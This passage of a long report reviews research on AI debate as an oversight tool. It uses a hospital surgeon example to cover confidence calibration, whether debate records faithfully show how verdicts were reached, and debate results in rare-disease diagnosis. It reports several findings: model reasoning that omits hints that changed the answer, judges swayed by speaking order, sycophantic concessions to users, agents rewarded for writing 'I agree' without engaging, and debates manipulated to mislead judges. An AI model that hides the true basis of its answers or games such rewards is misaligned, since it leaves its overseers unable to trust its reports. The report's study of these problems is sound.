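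If both sides will have assigned positions, the third measurement matters most, with a full debate instead of the critic's statement, because it directly tests whether surgeons reach better verdicts after a debate than alone. The other measurements help explain a disappointing result. If the critic is no better than the surgeon, the hospital needs a stronger critic, and more rounds are unlikely to help. If the critic is better but the surgeon rarely opens the file, the hospital could require her to open at least the entry that decided her verdict.

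## Measuring whether debate gives better-calibrated recommendations

The surgeon finished the hospital debate 80 percent sure of her decision. She needs to know how far to trust such figures, because the right decision can depend on them. If leaving a dying bowel for a day does four times as much harm as an unnecessary operation, she should operate whenever the chance that the bowel has lost its blood supply is above 20 percent. If a recommendation gives that chance as 10 percent, but 30 percent of patients given that estimate have the problem, she will wait when she should operate.

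In the most detailed experiment so far, debate made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy, while listening to a single adviser made it less reliable. The debaters were badly overconfident about winning. The largest improvements in calibration have come from adjusting agents' confidence based on past results, but the researchers who tried this used cooperative agents.

### Two ways to score confidence

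The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² over n cases, where pᵢ is the stated probability that the answer is right and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a judge is right in 6 of 10 cases and always states 90 percent confidence. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Stating 60 percent each time would have given 0.24. Always stating 50 percent gives 0.25 however many answers are right, so a judge who scores above 0.25 would have done better to state 50 percent every time.

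Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m. The table shows both measures for a judge who is right in 6 of 10 cases.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE |
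|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Always 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 80% in five cases (four right), 50% in five (two right) | 0.205 | 0.05 |

The judge who always says 60 percent has a calibration error of zero, but her confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts to trust. The judge in the last row is more useful and has a better Brier score.

If an answer has a probability q of being right and the judge states p, her average Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is zero when p equals q, so stating her true belief gives her the best score she can expect. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models' confidence, uses the Brier score for this reason. The second part depends on accuracy and shrinks as q rises above one half. A judge can therefore improve her score by being right more often, without becoming better calibrated.

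A debate produces several confidence figures to check, and one can be well calibrated while the others are not. In the hospital example, the debater for surgery put 75 percent on its answer, the debater for waiting put 35 percent on its own, and the surgeon said 80 percent. A system that combines such figures, or computes one from an argument graph, also produces a final figure to check.

### People judging claims about COVID-19

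Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Both groups judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

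In a debate, two GPT-4o agents argued over three rounds, one for "true" and one for "false", and the judge could question them after each round. In consultancy, one GPT-4o agent argued for a side chosen at random. The agents could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources, while the judges saw only the arguments. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the session. The results come from 448 sessions of each kind. The last row of the table, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the score the group would have had if every judge had stated the group's actual accuracy as their confidence.

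| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts (%) | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Brier score with confidence equal to accuracy | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.240 |

Before hearing any arguments, people scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 percent. They scored slightly better than 0.25 after a debate and much worse after consultancy. Comparing these scores with 0.25 treats a confidence rating of 70 as a 70 percent chance of being right, but some participants seem to have used the scale differently. The lowest band of initial confidence in the analysis runs from 0 to 40, even though people choosing between "true" and "false" should be at least 50 percent confident in their choice. The distance from 0.25 is therefore approximate. The difference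 between debate and consultancy is more reliable because people used the same scale in both.

A little over half of the improvement after debate (0.023 of 0.041) came from greater accuracy, and the rest came from confidence that fitted the verdicts better. But a constant rating of 70 percent would still have scored better than the judges' own ratings. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they gave ratings above 80 percent. After consultancy, accuracy hardly changed, so almost all of the decline came from misplaced confidence.

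Consultants were persuasive when they were wrong, which was part of the problem. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3 percent of the time when a consultant argued against it. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Those who began and ended with a wrong answer became 20.0 points more confident after consultancy and 9.9 points more confident after debate.

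Rahman and colleagues report that people with mainstream views finished with 71.1 percent accuracy after debate and 55.9 percent after consultancy. About half of this 15.2-point gap exists because consultancy made these people less accurate. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both in this group and among sceptics. Sceptics finished 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but that difference could be chance.

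Only 51 of the 68 consultancy judges went on to judge debates, and the researchers chose them partly for their thoughtful engagement in the consultancy sessions. Initial accuracy and Brier scores were about the same in both sets of sessions, so the debate judges don't seem to have known more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they already had practice. The study also had no group that reconsidered the claims without help, which it would need to measure how much people improve just by thinking again.

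Carro and colleagues also found that debate reduced overconfidence. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17 points before a debate and by 10 points afterwards. With consultancy, the gap grew from 6 points to 25. Debate offers less protection against overconfidence when someone designs the arguments to mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the most confident judges of manipulated debates were right less than half the time.

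Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. After debates, GPT-4o reached 69.8 percent accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7 percent, about the same as people. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3 percent when it judged in the role of one of the participants, based on a description that included the person's beliefs about COVID-19, and to 78.5 percent when the debaters also had the description. Debate beat consultancy for every judge, by 19 points for Qwen. But the comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model's confidence in its verdict would help the surgeon.

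### Debaters who both expect to win

Researchers can check whether debaters overestimate their chances of winning even when no one knows the right answer to the question being debated. Exactly one of the two sides wins each debate, so calibrated estimates must average 50 percent across all debaters. If both sides of a debate say they have a 75 percent chance of winning, their estimates add up to 150 percent, which is 50 points too high whoever wins.

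*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* reports 60 three-round debates in which ten models argued over six policy motions. The models included o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all much weaker than the models of late 2026. After each speech, the model that gave it privately bet between 0 and 100 that it would win.

The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case. It rose to 83.3 by the end, although hearing the opposing case should have lowered it. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides' final bets were 75 or higher. A debater that always put its chance of winning at 83 percent but won only half its debates would have a Brier score of 0.36, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent.

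The overconfidence persisted when models debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponent was equally capable. Their average bet rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When the instructions also stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, their average bet started at 50.0 and still rose to 57.1. Human college debaters in an earlier study showed a similar bias, giving themselves an average 65 percent chance of winning, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did. Because the models' estimates were nearly always high, a judge could learn little from them about which side had the stronger case.

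This result concerns winning debates rather than being right. The debaters argued for assigned sides, and policy motions have no correct answer. A model might expect to persuade the judge and still estimate the facts sensibly.

The hospital should therefore not ask its debaters how likely they are to win. It can instead ask each for the probability that the bowel has lost its blood supply, then add together the probability each gives its own side's answer. In the debate over recommendations, the two figures add up to 110%, so together the debaters were only slightly overconfident. If the total were 160%, the surgeon would have good reason to ignore both figures and look only at the evidence.

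### Agents that discuss the same evidence

Agents in a peer discussion aren't trying to win, but their confidence can be just as uninformative. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three GPT-5.5 Chat agents decide whether a text supported a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions, an advocate looked for support, and a domain expert checked that the text covered every part of the claim. They answered alone, read each other's arguments, and answered again. A fixed rule, usually a majority vote, then determined the final answer. The six tests contained 1,950 examples, and Ji ran each example with the agents in all six speaking orders.

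After the discussion, answers with a stated confidence of 60 to 70 percent were right 62.9 percent of the time, while those with 90 percent or more were right only about 58 percent. An agent's final confidence correlated much more strongly with its own earlier confidence (0.69) than with correctness (0.10).

In Ji's study, confidence became slightly more informative after discussion. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence 53.5 percent of the time in the first round and 60.6 percent in the second, where chance would be 50 percent. The improvement may have come from answering twice, because Ji had no agents that revised alone. *The Cost of Consensus* did make that comparison, and found that discussion made confidence less informative than revising alone did.

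The agents had little to learn from each other. They used the same model and read the same text, and most second-round arguments closely resembled first-round ones. The advocate and the domain expert usually made the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.86 between their errors.

The effect on accuracy is unclear. On a test of small changes to Wikipedia facts, the panel was 8.5 points more accurate than GPT-5 mini alone, but 1.3 points less accurate than a single reasoning model. On scientific claims, it was 4.4 points less accurate than GPT-5 mini. Ji points out that a fair test of the discussion would compare the panel with a single GPT-5.5 Chat agent.

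### Correcting overconfidence with past results

If the answers an agent gives with 90 percent confidence have been right 70 percent of the time, a program can replace 90 with 70 before anyone sees it. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, used this correction in a peer discussion called ConfMAD. GPT-4o mini discussed questions with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, and each agent could see the other's corrected confidence. If they still disagreed after the discussion, the system used the more confident agent's answer.

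The most reliable correction was Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to answers from a separate set of questions:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × s + B))

The original confidence is s, and the program chooses A and B so that the corrected figures match past accuracy as well as possible. Averaged over four tests and both pairs of models, this correction lowered the calibration error of the final answers from 0.23 to 0.10 when agents stated their confidence in words. It lowered the error more, from 0.27 to 0.03, when confidence was calculated from the probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Another method, which divided scores into bands and replaced each score with its band's past accuracy, sometimes increased the error.

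Average accuracy was 72.7 percent without confidence, 75.1 percent with uncorrected stated confidence and 76.3 percent with corrected confidence. Part of the gain may come from a change in the voting rule, because without confidence the system chose at random when its two agents disagreed. But the individual agents usually became more accurate too.

Lin and Hooi also tested the tit-for-tat method of Liang and colleagues, in which one agent must oppose the other's answer. It was the least accurate of the discussion methods in five of the eight comparisons. Lin and Hooi observed that the opposing agent often gave up a correct answer it would otherwise have given. They report calibration only for ConfMAD, so their results don't show whether the same correction would help a debate between opponents.

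### Training agents to state and use confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to give a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. The reward was proportional to log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one, where w is the confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence was therefore penalized two and a half times as heavily as one given with 60 percent. On difficult questions, training lowered calibration error from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen and from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama, while accuracy rose by only about one point. These figures describe the models after this first stage of training, before they learned to discuss answers.

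In the second stage, the models learned to take their peers' confidence into account. Choi and colleagues had shown that discussion adds nothing on average if agents just count each other's answers. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in the same mathematical model, agents' beliefs tend to improve if they give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right. For example, suppose an agent starts with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, which gives it a 70 percent belief in the right answer. It then sees five answers, each with a 70 percent chance of being right. If the right answers are more confident, so that the agent counts each of them as 0.9 and each wrong one as 0.5, its belief in the right answer rises to about 73 percent on average.

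The trained agents did slightly better than a vote. Averaged over six tests, five Qwen agents scored 70.3 percent in an ordinary discussion, 74.3 percent by voting without discussion, and 75.5 percent in a discussion after training. For Llama, the figures were 66.7, 68.5 and 70.9 percent. The vote used untrained models, so training may account for some of the difference. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to combine their peers' answers without a reward for calibration. When agents trained with and without that reward started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

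During training, agents began to ignore their peers and give only a final answer. To stop this, Zhu and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". The reward may encourage real engagement, but agents could also learn to write such phrases without considering their peers' arguments, and a surgeon reading the transcript could not easily tell the difference.

### Combining several agents' confidence

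If two agents each give the same answer with 80 percent confidence, and their errors are independent, the combined confidence should be (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 94 percent. But agents that have read the same file and each other's reasoning rely partly on the same evidence, so 94 percent is too high for them.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) correct for this in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* with a single discount, w, between 0 and 1. They convert each agent's confidence p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), then add the two values if the agents agree or take the difference if they don't. They multiply the result by w and convert it back into a probability. With w at 0.65, the two agents' combined confidence is 86 percent instead of 94.

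Elahi and colleagues tested the method on 30 pairs of small open models (3 to 32 billion parameters). The agents exchanged reasoning once, with instructions to cooperate. Each agent kept its original answer unless the exchange raised its confidence by more than a set amount. The researchers chose the discount weight w for each setting using questions with known answers. It was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, so counting the agents as independent almost always overstated the evidence. The discount lowered calibration error from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence and from 0.100 to 0.055 for confidence based on token probabilities, without changing any answers.

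The improvement over a single agent was smaller. When every method had the same final correction, the average Brier score based on stated confidence was 0.214 for the better single agent, 0.214 for ordinary discussion and 0.202 for the combined system. Ordinary discussion also reduced accuracy on four of the five tests, a problem the combined system mostly avoided.

The same applies to human judges. If two surgeons read the same debate and each is 80 percent sure, the hospital shouldn't combine their judgments as if they were independent and record 94 percent.

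### Forecasts that events can settle

DF-QuAD computes a strength for each claim. This strength is not a probability, but forecasting is a good way to test how well it works as one, because the outcomes eventually become known and no model can have learned them in training.

*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes an early system for combining arguments with forecasts. People or agents propose a change to the current forecast, argue about it, vote on the arguments and give new forecasts. The system blocks forecasts that are irrational given the forecaster's own arguments and votes. Presumably, someone who accepts every argument for raising a forecast could not then lower it. This makes forecasts consistent with the arguments, but they can still be badly wrong.

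At AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) presented *ArgLLM-App*, an online tool that builds an argument graph for any yes-or-no question. One of their examples is whether Ukraine will join the European Union before 2030. The tool uses the method of Freedman and colleagues, with DF-QuAD computing the final confidence. Users can change scores, add arguments or upload documents.

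A related paper by Gorur, Rago and Toni at the same conference applies argumentation to forecasting, with several agents that use different models and find their own sources. ArgLLM-App is a demonstration that doesn't include a test of its forecasts, so its final confidence should not yet count as a probability.

Outcomes could also help the hospital choose between rules for computing strength. For the original hospital graph, DF-QuAD gave 0.79 and quadratic energy gave 0.55. Suppose the graph's main claim had been that the bowel had lost its blood supply. If the claim were true, the squared error would be 0.04 for DF-QuAD and 0.20 for quadratic energy. If it were false, the errors would be 0.62 and 0.30. A single patient can't show which rule is better, but the average error over several hundred patients could.

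### What improves, and what the hospital should measure

The evidence for better calibration is strongest for human judges. They were better calibrated after debate than before it, and better than after consultancy, but they were members of the public judging facts they could not look up. None of these studies measured the calibration of specialists reviewing a patient's file, or compared debate with an adviser free to argue for the answer it believed. Debaters' confidence in winning became less realistic as the debate went on. In peer discussions, final confidence figures were better calibrated after researchers corrected them using known answers, but this correction still needs testing on debates between opponents.

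The hospital could run that test on past patients whose operations showed whether the bowel had lost its blood supply. One group of surgeons would estimate the probability that it had, first from the file alone and then after a debate. A second group would look at the file twice without a debate, and a third would hear one agent argue for its own answer. The hospital should also test the cheapest alternative, a single strong model with corrected confidence. It should report the Brier score alongside calibration error, so that a method can't do well by giving every patient the same average risk.

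With 200 patients in five confidence groups of 40, even a perfectly calibrated surgeon who said 80 percent could by chance be right from about 67 to 93 percent of the time. Her overall calibration error would be about 0.05 instead of 0. The hospital should therefore give little weight to a difference of a few hundredths between two methods.

A correction can also go out of date or be based on unrepresentative patients. Surgeons operate mainly when they suspect the bowel is in danger, so a correction based only on operated patients would probably overstate the risk for everyone else. The hospital should keep recording probabilities and outcomes once the system is in use, and refit the correction whenever it changes the models or the rules of the debate.

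## Checking whether the record shows how the decision was reached

A debate system leaves a record of the transcript, the verdict and sometimes an argument graph. Developers often call the system transparent because this record exists, but the word can mean any of three things:

- The record is readable, so someone who wasn't there can follow it.
- The record is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision.
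- The record is correctable, so a person can use it to find an error and change the decision.

The hospital debate is readable because a colleague could go through it the next morning and see why the second lactate result mattered. But if a model had judged the debate and favoured surgery only because the case for it came first, the record would be readable but not faithful. And if the 00:15 sample belonged to another patient and readers usually missed this, the record would not be correctable in practice.

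### A system described as transparent

*Aetheria* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial debate that decides whether text and images are harmful. A "strict" debater looks for risks, and a "loose" debater looks for innocent explanations, such as education or news reporting. Both run on GPT-4o-mini. After two rounds, an arbiter running on GPT-4o applies three rules in order. Good evidence of an innocent context makes the content safe. Otherwise, a concrete violation makes it unsafe. If neither is clear, the content counts as safe. The arbiter's report cites the evidence and the rule it applied.

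The debate improved accuracy. For images paired with text, the F1 score was 0.84 with the full system and 0.70 with the arbiter alone. He and colleagues also measured running time (6.9 seconds per item, excluding image processing) and tokens (about 11,700 per item). They did not measure transparency, but they rated their own system as strong on explainability and illustrated this with two cases. Nobody tested whether moderators could follow the reports, whether the cited evidence had determined the verdicts, or whether the reports helped anyone catch a mistake.

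On images with text, the F1 score was 0.850 after both one and two rounds of debate, which is a reason to check the record for faithfulness. In one of the two illustrated cases, the loose debater concedes in the second round. This looks like the turning point, but the arbiter might have reached the same verdict without that concession.

### Disagreement in the text and changes of position

Qian made the most detailed comparison of the messages agents send each other with the answers they go on to give. The agents were peers discussing matters of opinion, with no judge. Each agent first chose an answer and wrote a paragraph defending it. At each later turn, it replied to one message from a peer. In the same output, it rated its agreement with that message and restated its own answer and position, but its peers saw only the reply. Qian took five measurements from these discussions.

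| Measurement | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | The agent's own rating, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| Agreement in the text | Gemini 3.8 Flash rated replies without seeing the agent's rating or the instruction | Same rating as the agent's in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
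| Change at each turn | The agent's answer compared with its previous one | Answer changed in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
| Strength of position | Probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling gave to their current answer | Average rose from 92.1 to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3 to 96.9% for Inkling |
| Change over the whole discussion | The agent's last answer compared with its first | Same answer in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

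The second measurement shows that the hostile instructions changed the arguments as well as the ratings. But the agents often disagreed about the reasons for an answer rather than the answer itself. In one exchange, both agents rejected the statement that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under hostile instructions, one attacked two of the other's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. The other accepted both corrections and kept its answer. Someone skimming that exchange could mistake it for a dispute over the answer.

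As part of the fourth measurement, Qian also asked the two models how far they still agreed with their own earlier statements. After a peer disagreed, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's usually stayed the same. An objection could therefore weaken an agent's support for its reasons while its answer stayed almost certain. Much of that certainty arose before the agents exchanged arguments. The probability of Qwen's chosen answer rose from 45.9 to 93.0 percent between its first and second readings, which Qian attributes to the mere act of stating an answer.

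Explicit concessions were a better sign of a changed position than tone. Agents that strongly agreed with an objection to their own view changed their answer in 55 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the committee, while agents that kept disagreeing did so in at most 3.1 percent. The 55 to 100 percent range comes from only 16 to 20 turns per committee, and each agent wrote its rating and answer together, so some consistency between them is likely.

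Qian privately told some agents to oppose the message they were answering, and all of them did. Agents at the same points in the original discussions had strongly agreed 52.3 percent of the time. Anyone reading a record without such instructions would misunderstand why an agent objected, so the hospital should store every debater's instructions with the transcript.

Because the questions had no correct answers, an agent that kept its original answer was not necessarily being stubborn. Debaters before a judge are also supposed to defend their positions. In the hospital, the surgeon's changes of mind are the ones that matter. If she writes down her preferred option and her confidence before the debate and after each round, the record will show which round changed them.

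### Stated reasons and actual causes

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by changing something in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. In one example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a misleading hint changes the model's answer, but the written reasoning barely changes and never mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20 percent of the time.

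*Faithfulness as Information Flow* divides faithfulness into three conditions. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the question that affected the answer, and the model must use it. A convincing explanation can meet the first condition but fail the third if the model settled on its answer without using that reasoning and wrote the explanation afterwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

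The same review of earlier work notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and cites a finding that private drafts may be more faithful than visible answers. If so, the judge in a debate usually sees the less faithful text.

A debater assigned to argue for waiting does so because the hospital told it to, whatever its statement says about the patient. The transcript therefore can't explain why the debaters hold their positions. It might still explain the verdict, but a model judge's stated reasons can also differ from what determined its decision. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts depended on speaking order, and a judge with this bias may cite only the evidence.

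*Position* (2026) describes a test that the hospital could adapt. The tester changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model judge's stated reason for choosing surgery is that the lactate had not fallen, the hospital can rerun the debate on a copy of the file in which the second lactate result is normal. If the judge still chooses surgery and gives a different reason, its first explanation was at best incomplete.

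Dejl and colleagues call the graphs in ArgEval inherently faithful explanations, because a fixed formula computes the verdict from them. The graphs do explain that step faithfully, but they don't show why a language model wrote one argument and omitted another, or why it gave the lactate a score of 0.7. Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Glassbox* that their argument maps show a model's stated reasoning and not its internal computation.

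### Why insincere arguments can still be useful

Defenders of debate can accept these findings and reply that a judge can test the debaters' claims without knowing what they think. For example, the judge can check whether the nursing notes contain "00:15, lactate 4.2", whatever the debater's reason for quoting them.

Chen and colleagues gave their truth-seeking debaters instructions that follow this approach. Each debater had to name two to four concrete checks that would settle the dispute. The surgeon can carry out a check such as "If dehydration were the cause, fluids should have lowered the lactate" without trusting either side.

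This defence works well for claims that the judge can check and does check, though some model judges only summarise what the debaters said. It doesn't cover evidence that both debaters leave out. It also means no longer treating the transcript as an account of the debaters' own reasoning. A hospital that relies on this defence should describe the transcript to patients and reviewers as arguments that the surgeon examined, not as an explanation of how the AI reached its view.

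### What it takes to contest a verdict

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, set out formally how an argument graph should respond when a user changes it. They give each arrow a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength of the attack or support it carries. The rule for computing strengths should then meet these requirements:

- An arrow with a weight of 0 has no effect.
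- If every arrow into an argument has a weight of 0, the argument keeps its base score.
- An arrow that doesn't lead to the main claim, directly or through other arguments, can't affect it.
- Giving an attack more weight never strengthens its target, and giving a support more weight never weakens it.

Yin and colleagues proved that the usual rules, including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, meet these requirements in graphs without loops. They then defined the contestability problem as finding weights that give the main claim the strength a user wants. The claim is strongest when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. It is weakest when its supporters are cut off and its attackers are as strong as possible. Every strength in between is also possible.

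In the original hospital graph, "operate now" can have any strength from 0.20 to 0.85 under DF-QuAD. A surgeon who wanted 0.30 could get it by giving the high lactate a weight of 0 and the failure of fluids a weight of about 0.42. Yin and colleagues wrote a program that found suitable weights every time on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, in less than 1.5 seconds on average, but they did not test it with people.

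This method lets a surgeon change a verdict, but it would help them reach a wrong verdict as easily as a right one. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) warns that users may add misleading evidence, by accident or on purpose, and suggests restricting who can contribute and giving trusted contributors more weight. ArgEval's standard is stricter, since a correction should also improve decisions about other patients.

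The calculation used to find the weights may be more useful to the surgeon than the weights. It measures how much the claim's strength would change if each arrow changed slightly. In the hospital graph, this figure is 0.35 for the support from the high lactate, 0.24 for the fluids argument's attack on the dehydration argument, and −0.06 for the dehydration argument's attack on the claim. If she has only a minute, she should check the lactate result first and the record of fluids second.

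In ArgLLM-App, by Dejl and colleagues, users adjust base scores with sliders and add arguments with buttons. They can also type new information into a chat, and the system turns it into arguments. To avoid overloading users, the tool allows only two layers of arguments below the claim. But each argument can have up to four attackers and four supporters, so the largest graph has 73 arguments, far too many for a surgeon to check at night. Dejl and colleagues show an example with seven arguments and report no user study.

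Glassbox also lets users remove arguments, and after an edit the model must either adopt the change or defend its original map. In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper, and the map rates acceptance at 40 percent. She raises the score for her available time from 0.60 to 0.90, which brings the rating to 52 percent. The model then accepts her edit, drops an objection that her note answered, and produces a new map at 63 percent. Dropping the objection may have been right, but the model may instead have done so because models tend to agree with users. A hospital should therefore log the model's changes separately from the surgeon's.

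Adding maps had little consistent effect on accuracy. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored between 1.8 points lower and 1.0 point higher with weighted attack-and-support maps than with ordinary written reasoning on three tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.1 points lower with the maps on one of those tests. Nowak and colleagues have not yet studied whether the maps help people detect errors, but plan to.

### Whether people find the errors

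*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested argument graphs on 204 people. GPT-5.4 wrote a rationale for an answer to each of 15 puzzles, and five of the answers were wrong. One group read the rationales as organised text, and another saw the same content as graphs of supporting reasons and objections. Participants answered each puzzle before and after seeing the rationale. Separate groups worked on verbal and visual puzzles.

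On verbal puzzles, people who saw graphs followed wrong answers less often than people who saw text, by 14.4 percentage points, and replaced them with the right answer more often, by 12.7 points. The benefit came from the hard puzzles. People spent no more time with graphs than with text, but found them more demanding and less satisfying. On visual puzzles, however, people who saw graphs corrected wrong answers less often, by 23.3 points, and rejected right answers more often, by 18.6 points. They also spent less time on each puzzle (28.2 seconds, compared with 36.7 for text) and were more satisfied.

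A surgeon's opinion of a graph is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps her. The results also suggest using a graph for the argument about lactate and fluids but showing her the scan itself, because an abstract graph of an image's contents may discourage her from looking closely. However, the study used puzzles with one correct answer, and Wang and colleagues point out that real decisions often involve ambiguity and trade-offs.

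Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students to check solutions to school mathematics problems. Students judged 73.5 percent of the solutions correctly with plain text and 85.6 percent with an interactive graph of the calculation. They also took less time per problem with the graph, averaging 57.9 seconds instead of 64.7, but that difference could be due to chance.

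The accuracy scores are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent, better than any group. The rate at which students found the faulty step is better evidence, and it was 85.2 percent in the graph group and 66.1 percent in the text group. The improvement may not come from the graph, since the interface also had colour coding, a summary and step-by-step controls, and two other formats with similar features did almost as well. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy, location of errors and time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints.

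Both experiments used a single model's explanation. No published study seems to have asked people to find a planted error in the record of an adversarial debate, or in a graph made from one, and measured how long they took. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. measured whether people reached the right verdict after a debate, which doesn't show whether they found the faulty claim. Vasileiou et al. list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments saves time over working alone.

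The closest evidence on written debates is discouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered difficult factual questions with an AI assistant, and one group also saw a model's arguments for both possible answers. That group was about as accurate as the other but had worse Brier scores. Each argument was a single turn with no replies, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a full debate, but it suggests that printing both cases side by side is not enough.

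Even a debate that is easy to read can mislead. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes a human experiment designed around four possible causes: an early claim that anchors the reader, jargon, fallacies that readers overlook, and length. The planned experiment would have 400 people judge one debate each, to compare manipulated debates with ordinary ones.

The hospital can run the missing experiment on past cases. It could prepare 40 debate records and plant one error in each of ten, such as a blood result that a later test replaced. Surgeons would see some records as transcripts and others as graphs. For a third set, they would see only the patient's file and a recommendation based on the same error. The hospital would count the errors they find, the sound recommendations they reject, and the minutes they take. Most of the records should contain no errors, because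 surgeons who expect a mistake in every record will search harder than they would on a normal night.

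## Results in medicine, law, finance and business strategy

Most systems in these fields are cooperating teams or peer discussions, including some that their developers call debates. In the clearest medical comparison, an adversarial debate diagnosed the same patients correctly far less often than a cooperating team did, and much of the loss in accuracy came from a critic that had to object to every diagnosis. The cooperating systems have usually matched or modestly beaten a single model. None of these tests measured what happened after someone acted on a recommendation.

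### A debate and a team on the same patients

*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 302 published rare disease cases, each limited to what a doctor would know after a first consultation. In the debate, a proposer named a disease, a critic looked for contradictory evidence, the proposer defended its answer, and a judge made the final diagnosis. In the cooperating team, three agents gave separate opinions as a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist, and a chairman combined them. A third arrangement copied a hospital hierarchy: a junior doctor listed three diseases, a senior doctor cut the list to two, and a consultant picked one.

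GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, giving full marks for the right disease and half marks for a closely related one. The debate scored 27.3 percent, the team 49.8, the hierarchy 50.0 and a single agent 48.5. The last three scores are too close to rank, because the 1.5 points separating them amount to fewer than five correct diagnoses. But the debate scored 21 points below the single agent, a gap far too large to be chance.

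The critic had instructions to find contradictions however strong the diagnosis was, and this did the most harm in easy cases. On allergic diseases, the single agent scored 10 out of 10 and the debate scored 4. A keyword search found the correct disease in 44.0 percent of the debate transcripts, so the judge often rejected a correct answer that an agent had named. Sometimes the critic named the correct disease and the proposer persuaded the judge to reject it.

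This debate lacked most of the conditions that made a critic useful in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. One model played every part, so the critic had no clear advantage over the judge. The judge also seems to have received only the exchange, while the team's chairman read the case as well. The result is strong evidence against forcing a critic to object when the judge can't check the objection. The surgeon is better placed because she has the file, but her critic should still be free to report that it found no fault.

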